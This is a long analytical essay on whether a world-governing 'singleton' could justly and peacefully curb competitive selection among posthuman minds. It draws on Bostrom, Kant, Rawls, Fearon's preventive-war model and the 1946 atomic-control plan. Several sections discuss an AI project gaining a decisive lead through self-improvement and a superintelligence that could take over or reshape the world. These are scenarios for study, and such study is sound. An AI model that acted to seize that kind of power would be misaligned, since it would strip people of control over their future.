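The two men disagree openly about whether value is objective, but their practical dispute does not depend on the answer. Wilson objects to the claim on resources that comes with the way of life Hagen defends. If a man wants to divert a river, the farmers downstream need a say, even if his reason is admirable. Wilson's argument therefore works even if Hagen's life would be as valuable as anyone's. It also gives no reason to stop Hagen from working all day, as long as he takes no more than his share.

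Wilson came close to conceding this. When Hagen complained that the policy could make problem-solving much less efficient, Wilson replied that inefficiency only means things take longer, and asked what the hurry was once competition was dealt with. But in that case, Hagen's diligence threatens nobody either. On these premises, a singleton should limit copying and claims to resources, and leave people to spend their days as they like. Bostrom's separate tax codes for eudaemonic and non-eudaemonic agents go further than that.

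Wilson had one reason to care about the kind of mind as well as its appetite. He distinguished a mind that finds leisure undesirable from one that has removed its subjective experience. He thought the second could no longer feel empathy, though with enough computing power it could still calculate what others felt. He expected other rational agents to regard a mind with Hagen's stated aims as a "time bomb". If this prediction about how such minds would behave proved right, it would justify watching or restricting them, but it would not make their lives worthless.

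Hagen's uncertainty about morality also supports his case less than it seems to. If nobody knows what matters, it would be rash to let competition among minds eliminate most of the possibilities before anyone finds out. An authority that preserved many kinds of mind, including all-work minds, would suit his inquiry better than unrestricted selection.

Wilson's demand for universal approval has a similar weakness. If everyone affected has a veto, the town cannot carry out its plan. But the levy also affects everyone, and the town would veto it. Requiring unanimity therefore favours whatever happens when nobody acts, which in Bostrom's argument is selection.

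### What counts as eudaemonic

Bostrom's list includes philosophy, scientific discovery, friendship, parenting and sport. Hagen asked why a different life should count for less. Wilson replied by asking what else human life consists of, as distinct from a theorem-proving program on a computer. That is a fair description of human life, but it doesn't answer Hagen's question, which deserved a better reply. Some items on the list even support the case of the people whom the policy would tax. Hagen wanted to devote himself to something like scientific discovery, and the majority in the town could describe what they were doing as parenting on a large scale.

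Bostrom's definition does not settle such cases. If the townspeople redesign themselves to love improving the eighth decimal place, they are still conscious and value the activity for its own sake, so they seem to qualify. The tax office would then have to distinguish between a mind that loves tedious work and one that somebody built to love it, and explain why the difference matters, given that humans evolved to love their children.

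Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), divided theories of well-being into three kinds. Hedonists judge a life by how it feels, so they would approve of the town if its members enjoyed their work enough. Desire theorists hold that people do well when they get what they want, as the townspeople do. Only an objective list theory, on which friendship and play are good for people whether or not they want them, clearly condemns the town's choice. Opinion would be less divided about the mindless outsourcers, since most people who think about welfare find nothing of value in an economy where nobody feels anything. A singleton could therefore claim wider agreement for protecting consciousness than for protecting leisure, although its tax inspectors would find consciousness harder to detect.

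The political philosopher John Rawls doubted that people would agree on such a list. He argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that free people who reason well will go on disagreeing about the good life, and that a state can keep them all to one view only by oppressing them. Liberals usually respond that the state should take no side and restrict only what harms others.

A singleton could have neutral reasons, in this sense, for laws that still favour some ways of life over others. Suppose it requires everyone who makes a copy to give the copy a fixed amount of property. The rule would apply equally to poets and fitness-maximizers, and the singleton could defend it as protecting other people's shares, without judging how anyone lives. The rule would stop the town's population from doubling every ten days, because the town's wealth could not grow that fast. But it would not stop the slower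 selection in which all-work minds reinvest everything and own half the world after 480 years. To prevent that, the singleton would have to tax saving or subsidise spending on leisure, and it could hardly justify either without saying that leisure is worth protecting.

### Kant, Rawls and the loss of exit

Philosophers had argued about the right to rule the whole world long before anyone thought of uploads. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant hoped that states would end war by joining a league in which each kept its independence. He preferred separate states, even with war always possible, to one power that absorbed the rest. He thought that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. Yet he also held that reason alone would recommend a state of all peoples, and he settled for a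 league because the states of his time would not accept such a state.

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls followed Kant in expecting a world government to be either a global despotism or a fragile empire, torn by civil strife as regions and peoples tried to win their freedom. He gave the prediction little support of his own, and part of Kant's case depends on slow communications, which kept an eighteenth-century government from watching a village a month's ride away. Modern surveillance might keep the law equally strong everywhere, at least on one planet. That would prevent the anarchy but not the despotism Kant feared.

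Rawls's alternative is a society of independent peoples who tolerate one another, including some who are not liberal. He held that a people that fails to regulate its numbers cannot make up for it by conquest, or by moving into another people's territory without consent. This rule fits the town surprisingly well. Its members could copy themselves as often as they liked on their own computers, but would have to put up with the crowding. On this view, the neighbours need good borders but no world government. This does not resolve Bostrom's doubts about whether borders would hold against a much stronger neighbour.

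Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University, argued against world government in a more recent essay for the libertarian Cato Institute. He favours free trade and a strong presumption of open borders, and he opposes a world state because nobody could emigrate from it. He thinks people make better choices when they "vote with their feet", by choosing where to live, than when they vote in elections. One ballot almost never changes a result, so most voters sensibly learn little about politics. A family that decides where to live gets the government it chose, so it has good reason to study the options.

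Whether people can leave also affects whether they have consented to a government. John Locke argued that someone who stays in a country tacitly agrees to obey its laws. David Hume replied in 1748 that one might as well say a man who was carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by staying aboard, when he would drown if he left. Hume was thinking of poor peasants who knew no foreign language and could not afford to move, but under a singleton nobody would be able to leave.

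Somin admits that a world government might make it easier to move between regions by removing national barriers, though he notes that many governments restrict migration even inside their own borders. If the singleton did allow free movement, the 1,000 dissenters in the town could move to a place with concerts. Fitness-maximizers, who would have the strongest reason to leave, could not avoid the levy by moving. This is deliberate, because Bostrom's levy is a worldwide minimum tax on certain minds and fails as soon as one country may opt out. Somin opposes a similar plan by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, for a 15 per cent minimum tax on multinational firms, because it would suppress competition between tax systems.

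Somin also doubts that global problems require a world government. A few major powers can reach an agreement even if smaller countries refuse to contribute. Governments used a voluntary treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, to greatly reduce the pollution that was damaging the ozone layer. This approach works when a country outside the treaty stays small, but a country of fast-copying minds would grow.

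### Votes for everyone affected

Other writers thought democracy could supply the missing authority. James Hughes, a sociologist who had led the World Transhumanist Association, defended human enhancement in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) but wanted democratic governments to make it safe and available to everyone. He later proposed a global system to regulate technologies that could cause catastrophe. The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö went further in *Global Democracy* (2008), arguing for an elected world government with sovereign power.

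The usual argument for a wider electorate is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. In 2007 the political theorist Robert Goodin concluded from this principle that virtually everyone in the world should have a vote on virtually everything, because almost any decision might affect almost anyone, depending on what the voters choose. The town's plan is a much clearer case than most. The 9,000 voted fairly, but their neighbours had no vote and would bear many of the consequences. A world parliament could reasonably say that the decision was not the town's to make.

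Hughes holds that rights belong to persons, whether or not they are human. The townspeople would remain persons after they gave up leisure, so they would keep their votes, and every copy would presumably get one too. One upload that doubled every ten days could outnumber the eight billion people on Earth in about eleven months. A world democracy would have to limit copying before it let uploads vote, or give a person and all his copies one shared vote. A shared vote seems unfair to copies who have lived apart for years and no longer agree.

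The problem extends beyond voting rules. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider digital minds that might have far stronger claims than humans to resources and influence, partly because there could be so many of them. If every mind counts equally, nine million copies have a strong case for more space than their thousand dissenting neighbours. A government that rejected this case would need a better reason than that it existed before the copies did.

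The question of authority is harder still when it involves minds that do not yet exist. The town's copies would probably endorse the vote that created them, since they would inherit the preferences of its supporters, and the descendants of eudaemonic agents would probably endorse the levy for the same reason. An authority that decides which minds multiply also decides who will vote on its record after a few generations. Later approval therefore gives little support to either side.

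Neither side can easily claim to be protecting the rights of the unborn, because, as Parfit pointed out, many policies change which people come into existence. If the singleton stops the town from growing, the millions of copies never exist and so have no complaint. The same is true of the poets whom the copies would crowd out if the singleton let the town grow. One can still argue that a future with poets in it is better, or that people now alive want one, but neither argument rests on the rights of the unborn.

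### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Yudkowsky's scheme, which Wilson had in mind, was an attempt to answer the question of who decides. He set it out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), first under the name "Collective Volition". He wanted to find a goal for an AI powerful enough to reshape the world, without letting its programmers impose their own morals on everybody else. He proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together.

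In his simplest illustration, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this serves Fred's wish better by giving him box B. The AI would do the same for much harder questions and for all of humanity at once, predicting how each person's wishes would develop. It would act only where those wishes agreed and its predictions were certain enough, and it would need less agreement to refrain from something than to do it. The result would be provisional, because extrapolated humanity could replace the procedure with a better one.

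McCluskey, also on SL4, asked whether anyone should be upset if fully informed people decided to give up subjective experience. Wilson answered that being fully informed is less simple than it sounds. When a question is too complex for a person to understand, something more intelligent has to form an opinion for him, based on his preferences. The scheme creates this adviser by extrapolating the person himself. But the extrapolation might remove something he would have thought important, and he could not recognise the loss, nor would his improved self report it. Hagen, for example, might lose his capacity for friendship over a million years of improvement and not notice.

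To catch such losses, Wilson wanted the AI to act as a neutral party and question the extrapolated people. He recognized that this would make it harder to keep their knowledge of being in a simulation from influencing them. He also doubted that the programmers could treat the process as a sealed box, as Yudkowsky wished for ethical reasons. They would probably need many trial runs, and would inevitably glimpse the futures that the process might choose. If they can adjust the process after seeing its answer, they have some power to decide that answer.

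That is a practical form of the scheme's main difficulty. There are many ways to make a person wiser, and they may lead to different wishes. Somebody has to choose one of these ways before the extrapolation starts, and using the extrapolated wishes to justify that choice would be circular. Isaiah Berlin warned in a 1958 lecture against confusing what a person actually chooses with what he would choose if he were something he is not, because rulers can then coerce people in the name of their "real" selves. Yudkowsky's requirement of broad agreement limits this danger, but it does not give Hagen a reason to obey a wiser version of Hagen who never existed.

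The scheme gives a clear answer about the town only if humanity's wishes would agree. If nearly everyone would, on reflection, want to stop unlimited copying, the AI stops it, and can tell the 9,000 that it also considered what they would want on reflection. If people would remain divided, the AI does nothing. But the town then continues to multiply, so the wishes of the most prolific prevail. Doing nothing is sensible when delay does little harm, but when minds double every ten days, it in effect lets the town decide for its neighbours.

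Bostrom later treated the scheme as a serious option in *Superintelligence* (2014). The mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2014), discussing the book on his blog, considered an alternative that Bostrom calls moral rightness. Under this alternative, a superintelligence would try to discover what is objectively right, as humans have so far failed to do, and adopt it as its own goal. This is close to Hagen's plan, with a machine doing the work in his place. If it succeeded, nobody would need to count people or extrapolate their wishes. But in *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund had already given the democrat's reply to experts who claim to know best: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Hagen could not have used that reply, since he cared only about what was objectively right and would have had to accept the machine's finding even if it favored leisure.

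### "Not Taking Over the World"

In December 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about this on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. Hanson had accused Yudkowsky of wanting to take over the world. Yudkowsky replied in *Not Taking Over the World* that if an AI could improve itself extremely fast, and its makers were skilled enough to choose its goals, it would take some work to find a way not to take over the world. He asked Hanson to imagine having unlimited power, and argued that doing nothing would also be a choice, because the sick would stay sick when Hanson could have cured them. He allowed that a person who did not trust himself not to destroy the world would be right to leave the power alone.

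Hanson objected that needing an answer now is a heavy burden when the problem seems unlikely to arise. One commenter thought the problem more likely than Hanson did, because competition can end in a singleton but a singleton, once established, does not turn back into competition. The commenter added that a singleton might form through voluntary mergers, without a conqueror, and that a good answer would persuade more people to work towards one. A singleton formed this way would have the consent of its founders, which is more than most states have, but not the consent of anyone who arrived later.

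Their disagreement affects how much authority steering needs. In a message to the Extropians list about cloning, Hanson had remarked that parents would choose their children's genes, but that selection would continue as always and humanity as a whole would not control it. While that remains true, nobody is responsible for the result as a ruler would be, and critics can fairly ask anyone who proposes to take charge what gives them the right. Once some agency can control selection, it is responsible for what it allows as well as what it forbids. Letting the town go ahead would settle how much the neighbours' descendants will own, and intervening would overrule 9,000 people on how they should live. The agency could refer the matter to a world parliament or to an extrapolated humanity, but it would first have to choose between them and decide how many votes to give the copies.

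## Whether a singleton could be created without a catastrophic war

Even if a world authority had the best possible claim to rule, existing powers could use their armies to resist it. The attempt to create it could then cause a war as destructive as anything the singleton was meant to prevent. Bostrom conceded part of this in his note on singletons. He wrote that some ways of creating one could be costly and risky, especially if one nation or group tried to do it by force while its opponents still had significant power. He added in brackets that trying to prevent a singleton could be costly and risky too.

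He also named ways a singleton could form without force. Support for one might grow gradually as global problems became more obvious, and a catastrophe might speed this up. Everyone might come to accept the same values or moral code. Only the route in which a single agency gains a decisive lead in technology looks much like conquest.

### Agreement, gradual union and disaster

The simplest way to create a singleton without a catastrophic war is for the leading states to agree to one. Each would have to expect to do better under a common authority than outside it, and to trust the others to keep their word. Posthuman selection makes agreement harder because a state that expects to win the competition has little reason to sign. Trust is also hard for any state that must give up the weapons it would need if the others cheated. Bostrom thought that better surveillance and reliable lie detection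 might help a singleton form, and that wider use of cryptography might hinder one that relied on strong central control.

A gradual union would require less of countries at each step. Caplan, who feared the result, described in detail how it might happen. In 2008 he judged that the countries of western and central Europe had gone perhaps halfway to a regional government without any conquest. He thought that if the European Union kept free trade among its members and shut others out, other regions might form trading blocs in response. The blocs might grow into political unions, as Europe's had, and a few super-nations might eventually merge. He did not expect this in the near future, because of nationalism and the recent tendency of countries to break up.

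A singleton could not let its members leave, since a member that can leave can also drop the levy on fitness-maximizers. A union that is going to become a singleton therefore has to end the right to leave at some point, and its members may disagree about whether it has already done so. Britain left the European Union peacefully in 2020 because the Union's treaties let members leave. The American states also formed their union by agreement, but eleven of them tried to leave in 1860 and 1861, and more than 600,000 people died in the war that settled whether they could.

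A disaster might persuade states to accept a singleton they would otherwise refuse. Bostrom pointed out that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew directly out of world wars. But the disaster would have to be terrible enough to change governments' minds, leave them able to cooperate, and lead them all to the same conclusion. The two world wars killed perhaps 80 million people, yet neither of the organisations that followed could levy taxes or coerce a great power. If the disaster has to be a war, the objection still stands, since the singleton would not have been created peacefully. Posthuman selection might also never cause such a disaster, because in the earlier example everyone is getting richer while the fitness-maximizers slowly gain ground.

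### A shared moral code

A self-enforcing moral code could spread without any government agreeing to it, once enough people followed it and could catch cheats.

But a second code could spread in the same way. If followers of each code favour their own, people gain by joining whichever code most people around them follow. The world could settle into two blocs that each treated outsiders badly. A code can also split after it has spread. China and the Soviet Union both professed Marxism-Leninism, and in 1969 their troops fought each other on the border.

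*Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi's paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns against ruling out a peaceful route to a singleton. It gives the example of someone in the year 600 wondering whether one state would ever control the whole Middle East and North Africa. That person would probably have thought about Persia and Byzantium and missed the rise of Islam. The example is a good reason for caution about prediction, but it doesn't illustrate a peaceful route, since Arab armies conquered most of that territory.

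If people converged on the same values, less enforcement would seem to be necessary. Assadi gives three reasons this might happen. Political disagreements may mostly be about facts, which research could settle. There may be moral facts for people to discover. Or people's ideals may be much the same once everyone has thought hard enough. Nobody has established any of these, and Assadi does not claim otherwise.

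Selection could produce a less helpful kind of agreement, in which every surviving agent wants to make as many copies of itself as possible. Each would then want the same resources for its own copies. Francis I of France reportedly said that he and the Emperor Charles V agreed in this way, because they both wanted Milan.

### Why a rising power cannot promise to be fair

The prospect of conquest by a technological leader is itself dangerous. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why states that understood their situation perfectly would fight. War destroys things that both sides want, so there should always be some division of the spoils that both would prefer to fighting. One of his answers was that a state may be unable to commit to keeping that division later.

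Suppose two equally strong blocs, North and South, could fight for control of everything that matters to them. Each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and each would lose 10 per cent of the total value by fighting. War is then worth 50 − 10, or 40 per cent, to each. An equal split is worth 50 per cent, so both should prefer it.

Suppose that North will soon make a breakthrough that raises its chance of winning to 90 per cent. War would then be worth 80 per cent to North, so it would accept no settlement that gave it less, and South would get at most 20 per cent. Fighting now is worth 40 per cent to South, so it attacks, although both blocs know that an equal split would be better for both.

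North would gladly promise to keep to the equal split, but nobody could hold it to that once it was stronger. As Fearon puts it, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, so South could be afraid even without expecting an invasion. The 20 per cent is also South's best case. In Fearon's model, the rising state makes the demands and leaves the other side only what it could get by fighting, which for South would be 10 − 10, or nothing.

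The example assumes that the breakthrough determines the long-run outcome, so what happens before it hardly matters. Otherwise North could compensate South in advance. If the time before the breakthrough were worth a quarter of everything at stake, North could give South all of that quarter and 20 per cent of the rest. South would get 25 + 15, or 40 per cent of the total, as much as it could expect from war. On Fearon's harsher assumption, the time before the breakthrough would have to be worth 40 per cent of the total. But a singleton might last for millions of years, and a few years of concessions beforehand are worth almost nothing by comparison. Rivals therefore have more reason to fight before a singleton forms if they expect it to be more permanent.

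War is easier to avoid when both sides expect to lose more by fighting. If each bloc expected to lose 20 per cent by fighting, war now would be worth 30 to South. North would later accept 70, which could leave South with the same 30, so South would gain nothing by attacking early.

Fearon mentions two remedies. A third party could guarantee the agreement, or the rising state could give away part of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did by letting rivals gain territory in compensation. A singleton would be the guarantor that North and South lack, but they need such a guarantor before they can safely create a singleton.

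The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of the Russian army, and Russia could not have credibly promised to go easy on Austria in the Balkans once it was stronger. But Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and he thinks the fear mainly made them more willing to take the risk.

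On this reading, South's attack supports Bostrom's counterpoint because it is a war to prevent a singleton. Someone who opposes a singleton because creating it might cause a war has to explain how to stop one from forming without causing the same war.

### A nanotechnology arms race

Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, who founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, described such a race in their chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Their concern was nanofactories, machines that would build products from simple molecules with atomic precision. Those products could include weapons and more nanofactories. Phoenix and Treder thought it technically plausible that someone would build a nanofactory before 2020, but nobody has done so.

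Phoenix and Treder guessed that a country's manufacturing capacity might double in as little as a few days. If it doubled every three days, a sixty-day lead would allow twenty doublings, giving the leader about a million times its rival's capacity, unless the leader ran out of energy, materials or good designs first. They therefore thought that a lead of even a few months could be decisive.

They expected this race to be less stable than the nuclear one. The Cold War had two main contestants, which reached a rough balance, and for other countries building a bomb was slow, expensive and hard to hide. Nanofactories would be cheap and small ones easy to smuggle, so many states might join the race. An aggressor could send robots in place of soldiers and quickly rebuild whatever the fighting destroyed. Countries that could make everything at home would also have less trade to lose. In the example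 of North and South, the cost of war would fall below 10 per cent and the coming shift in power would grow, and both changes favour an early attack.

Striking first might itself be an advantage. Suppose that North and South are equal and will stay equal, but whichever attacks first wins 65 per cent of the time. If each side's losses from war equal 10 per cent of what is at stake, attacking first is worth 55 per cent to each, and no division can give both that much. Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism underlies both pre-emptive attacks like this and preventive wars.

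Phoenix and Treder argued that if every government believed that striking first was to its advantage, the first to build a nanofactory would know that it was first, because an earlier builder would already have attacked it. It would then have a short time to strike safely. They thought that the resulting struggle, if it did not end in a terminal war, could well produce a global dictator. They saw a high chance of war with nanotechnology weapons, or of domination by governments that had them, before the end of the century.

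That estimate depends on the lead being large. Mark Gubrud, whom Phoenix and Treder cite, had argued in 1997 that several countries would develop the technology at about the same pace, so none would have a clear advantage. They replied only that this was unclear. They also did not know whether nanotechnology would make attack or defence easier. If defence were easier, many powers could coexist. Phoenix and Treder suggested an open research organisation that would develop defensive technology and give it to everyone.

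They also warned that the argument for instability might provoke needless attacks if it were wrong but people believed it. Telling governments that the first to make a breakthrough may rule forever carries the same risk.

### The plan of 1946

Governments faced a milder version of this problem in 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, and a panel led by David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority control uranium supplies and run every plant that could produce bomb material. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a stricter version to the United Nations. The authority would have wide inspection powers, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. America would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only once the control system was working.

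This authority would have had a monopoly on the means of making the most powerful weapon of its time. It still would not have been a singleton, because it would have lacked a general power to tax or govern.

Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, then work out controls. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and give up its own programme while America still had bombs and knew how to make more, whereas Gromyko's would have had America give up its advantage in return for a promise. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American approach in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

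The commitment problem explains much, but not all, of this failure. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he might have refused any plan that let foreigners inspect Soviet industry.

Fearon's reasoning also implies that America had a motive to attack before its monopoly ended. Some people came close to recommending this, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who argued in the late 1940s for threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. President Truman's government did not follow this advice. In mid-1946 it had only about nine bombs, the Red Army could probably have overrun much of western Europe, and Americans had just finished fighting a world war. Many officials also expected the monopoly to last longer than it did.

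America stood to lose its lead, which is much less serious than being subjugated. Suppose its chance of winning a war was going to fall from 80 per cent to 50, and each side expected to lose 15 per cent of everything by fighting. An early war would then be pointless. America would get 65 per cent (80 − 15) by fighting early, but it could also get 65 per cent by waiting, because the Soviet Union would later settle for 35 per cent (50 − 15).

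The case therefore supports only part of the objection. It shows how hard it is to agree on a common authority when each side wants the other to disarm first. But the failure to agree did not lead to a preventive war, and the divided world avoided nuclear war for the next four decades. A single case cannot show that the world would also have avoided nuclear war if the expected shift had been as large and final as the one Phoenix and Treder described.

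### How long a lead would last

Bostrom thought the leader could use its superiority to stop others from catching up, at least in the areas that mattered for its own security. Caplan doubted that any monopoly would last long enough, because he thought modern communications spread knowledge too quickly. The atomic bomb gives him some support, since America's monopoly lasted four years and spies helped to end it. But America made little use of its lead to stop others from catching up. If machines doubled their output every few days, the leader would also need to keep the secret for only a few months.

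Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the same question on Overcoming Bias in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI project might advance faster than the rest of the world, because an AI able to improve its own design would use each improvement to find the next. He compared this to a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies away if each fission sets off slightly less than one more on average, but keeps growing until somebody stops it if the average is slightly above one. He also pointed to human evolution, in which modest changes to an ape's brain eventually produced a species that dominated all the others.

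Hanson answered that economic growth comes from many small improvements, which most people get from others by trade or copying. A project that shared nothing would have to produce nearly everything for itself. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse in the 1960s and hoped that better tools would help it make still better ones. The tools changed the world, but Engelbart's group did not gain control of it. Hanson also thought that farming and industry had spread widely enough that the places where they began did not keep all the gains.

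Both men argued from analogies, and each had to explain why his were the right ones. For example, a better tool does not change the engineer who uses it, whereas Yudkowsky's AI would be improving the thing that did the engineering.

A preventive war is most likely when other powers can see a decisive lead coming and are still strong enough to act against it. Bostrom's concession about force covers the same situation. The risk is lower if leads stay small or grow very quickly. If Hanson is right, no project gets far enough ahead to be worth attacking, but no project creates a singleton this way either. If the most extreme version of Yudkowsky's view is right, a project might go from obscurity to supremacy before its rivals could respond.

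Assadi considers a case of this intermediate kind. By his figures, the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. He suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country that now has 15 per cent to, say, 95 per cent. That estimate is generous, because Britain's output rose about seventeenfold relative to the rest of the world's, and the same increase would take a country from 15 per cent to about 75 per cent. The country would still produce three times as much as the rest of the world combined. Britain, however, never conquered the other great powers, and several of them later industrialised too.

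Wealth may not be the deciding factor. Assadi notes that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but far more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and can shell Seoul. If only one nuclear power learned to block missiles, it might be able to conquer the world without becoming any richer.

### Whether competition would end in a singleton anyway

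The "detour" through war in Bostrom's essay on evolution is in effect a reply to the whole objection. Bostrom imagines that property rights break down among posthuman minds and that they go to war over resources. He expects alliances to include both eudaemonic agents and fitness-maximizers and to compete for members, rather than the two kinds fighting each other as two species might. Unlike people, advanced minds might also be able to prove that they had committed themselves permanently to an alliance, perhaps by letting others scan and adjust their motives. Some eudaemonic agents would then make good bargains with the side that went on to win, and the survivors would be permanently safe because nobody could change sides after the victory.

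Bostrom counts such an alliance as a singleton, so he concludes that the war would be a costly and risky way to reach an outcome that people could reach directly. He assumes that nobody uses a doomsday weapon, and admits that this assumption is not harmless.

The reply partly answers the view that avoiding a singleton would avoid the war. It does less to show that a direct route to a singleton exists. South would still attack even if both North and South could see that war was wasteful.

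If North could permanently commit to the equal split before its breakthrough, South would have no reason to fight. So the technology that ends Bostrom's war could also prevent the war if it became available early enough. If it never became available, the winning alliance might break up like any other, and the war would not lead to a singleton. The danger is that it arrives only after the powers have started fighting. It would also have to work on whole states and coalitions, which the ability to read one upload's motives does not guarantee.

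Wei Dai, a computer engineer whom Bostrom had thanked for comments on the evolution essay, made a more general reply in a 2008 comment to Hanson, saying that competition can turn into a singleton but not the reverse. Given enough time, even a small chance of that change would make a singleton likely. If the chance were 1 per cent per century, a singleton would be more likely than not within about 7,000 years.

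Dai did not think rivals could avoid this by scattering through space. Under the physics he assumed, the amount of the most valuable physical resource grows with the square of the mass gathered in one place, so ten equal masses are worth ten times as much together as apart. Most competitors would therefore stay near the centre, where one of them might eventually dominate the rest.

His asymmetry is partly a matter of definition. A singleton can defeat every threat to its supremacy while it remains one, but that does not establish how long a real organisation could keep that power. China's Han dynasty ruled a unified empire for most of four centuries, then broke up into three kingdoms in the third century. It was not a singleton, since it had neighbours, but it collapsed largely from internal causes. If a singleton had a 1 per cent chance per century of forming and the same chance of breaking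 down, the world would have one only half the time in the long run.

The asymmetry also doesn't imply a war, since Dai allowed for voluntary mergers. If he was right that the step is irreversible, people have good reason to care which route they take, but his argument gives them no way to choose one.

### Assadi's assessment of the routes

Assadi discusses Bostrom's problem as an "evolutionary future", a future that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers seem to have been more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but the same land fed more of them, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over it.

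He thinks a world government could prevent such a future, and that it could arise voluntarily, by conquest, or more probably by some mixture of the two. Existing international bodies are still far from a voluntary world government. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country that tries to build a bomb, but it cannot use force. Assadi grants that living things and human societies have both formed larger and larger units over time, but notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world. A world government that lasted a million years would also cover only a small part of the time that remains for life on Earth.

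Unlike Bostrom, Assadi does not hold that only a singleton could keep competition from shaping the future. Strong cooperation among independent powers might be enough, though Bostrom would probably count the strongest forms of it as a singleton. Technology that made defence much easier than attack might also be enough, since a community that nobody could conquer could ignore its competitors. If competition would certainly shape the future without any of these three conditions, the chance that it will is at least the chance that all three are missing. Assadi gives no figures, but someone who put the chance of missing each condition at 70 per cent, given that the earlier ones were missing, would get a minimum of about 34 per cent.

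He is cautious about acting on this because the effort might achieve little, and promoting a world government would increase the risk of a global tyranny. He suggests that promoting cooperation among many powers may be more promising.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* raises more concern about the period before any such cooperation exists. It applies Fearon's analysis to a race for superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state succeeds, which it attributes mainly to commitment problems.

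Assadi discusses ways to reduce those problems. States could place large sums with a third party and forfeit them if they broke a treaty. They might also jointly build "treaty bots", machines that would enforce an agreement whatever either side later wanted. Each side would have to trust a machine its rival had helped to design, and a programming contest in 2015 showed how hard that could be. Entrants had to write nuclear warhead inspection software that looked honest to expert readers but secretly let one side cheat. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a country could have got credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

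## Weighing a bad singleton against unchecked selection

If the world were safe without a singleton, a serious risk of war or tyranny would be a conclusive reason not to create one. If Bostrom is right about selection, it may not be. Caplan's one-in-four chance of a thousand-year tyranny would be worth accepting if mindless outsourcers were otherwise certain to take over, but not if they were very unlikely to. The other risks must also be compared with the danger of doing nothing, so none of these objections is conclusive on its own.

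### Armstrong's standard

Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to make this comparison in *Singleton*, posted on LessWrong around 2013. He wanted to know whether people who worry about existential risk should promote or oppose world government. He gave his first impressions and a research plan that he hoped social scientists would carry out. Researchers would estimate the chance that a world government becomes tyrannical and, separately, how much it would reduce other dangers. Armstrong did not discuss posthuman selection, but his method works equally well for it.

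Armstrong calls a singleton acceptable if it is at least as good as any developed democracy of today. He admits that this may look timid. But people with very different ideals mostly agree that a democratic world government would be better than a despotic one, so they can discuss how likely each is without settling their other disagreements. Someone who hopes for a socialist or libertarian paradise has to estimate both the chance of reaching it and the chance that it would turn out to be a paradise, and the people who want it most are the least reliable judges. Armstrong also expects a democratic singleton to be only a stage on the way to AI or some other radical technology.

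Armstrong's standard is too low for Bostrom's purposes. Today's democracies let people save and reinvest as much as they like, and a world government that did the same would let fitness-maximizers gain on everyone else, which Bostrom wanted a singleton to prevent.

To judge the risk of tyranny, Armstrong looked at past regimes that had changed without a popular revolution, since a world tyranny with good surveillance could presumably prevent one. Some democracies had become dictatorships, some dictatorships had softened after a leader's death, and half-democracies such as nineteenth-century Britain had become fuller ones. He concluded informally that dictatorships are not attractors (conditions that societies tend to drift into and then stay in). He thought regimes were especially likely to get worse just after a dramatic or violent transition, and unlikely to get much worse after the first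 few generations of leaders.

This is more hopeful than Caplan's view, although both men rely on many of the same events. Caplan thought that communist rulers softened because they could see richer and freer countries, and under a world state there would be no other countries to see. Armstrong recognised this problem and suggested studying isolated societies. Besides Tokugawa Japan, he mentioned the heart of the Roman Empire, at times when its citizens thought nothing beyond the borders mattered, and remote villages, where neighbours watch each other almost as closely as a surveillance state would. But he had no results from such studies, so his impression that dictatorships don't last is based on a world of many countries and may not hold under a world state.

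Armstrong distrusted expert predictions, citing the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that political experts predict badly, that those who rely on one big idea do worse than those who draw on many, and that some simple algorithms beat both. He therefore wanted researchers to build small models of cause and effect, fit them to some countries and test them on others. He also warned against letting novels such as *1984* shape expectations. Caplan is open to that criticism because he borrowed Orwell's list of the ways a ruling group can fall.

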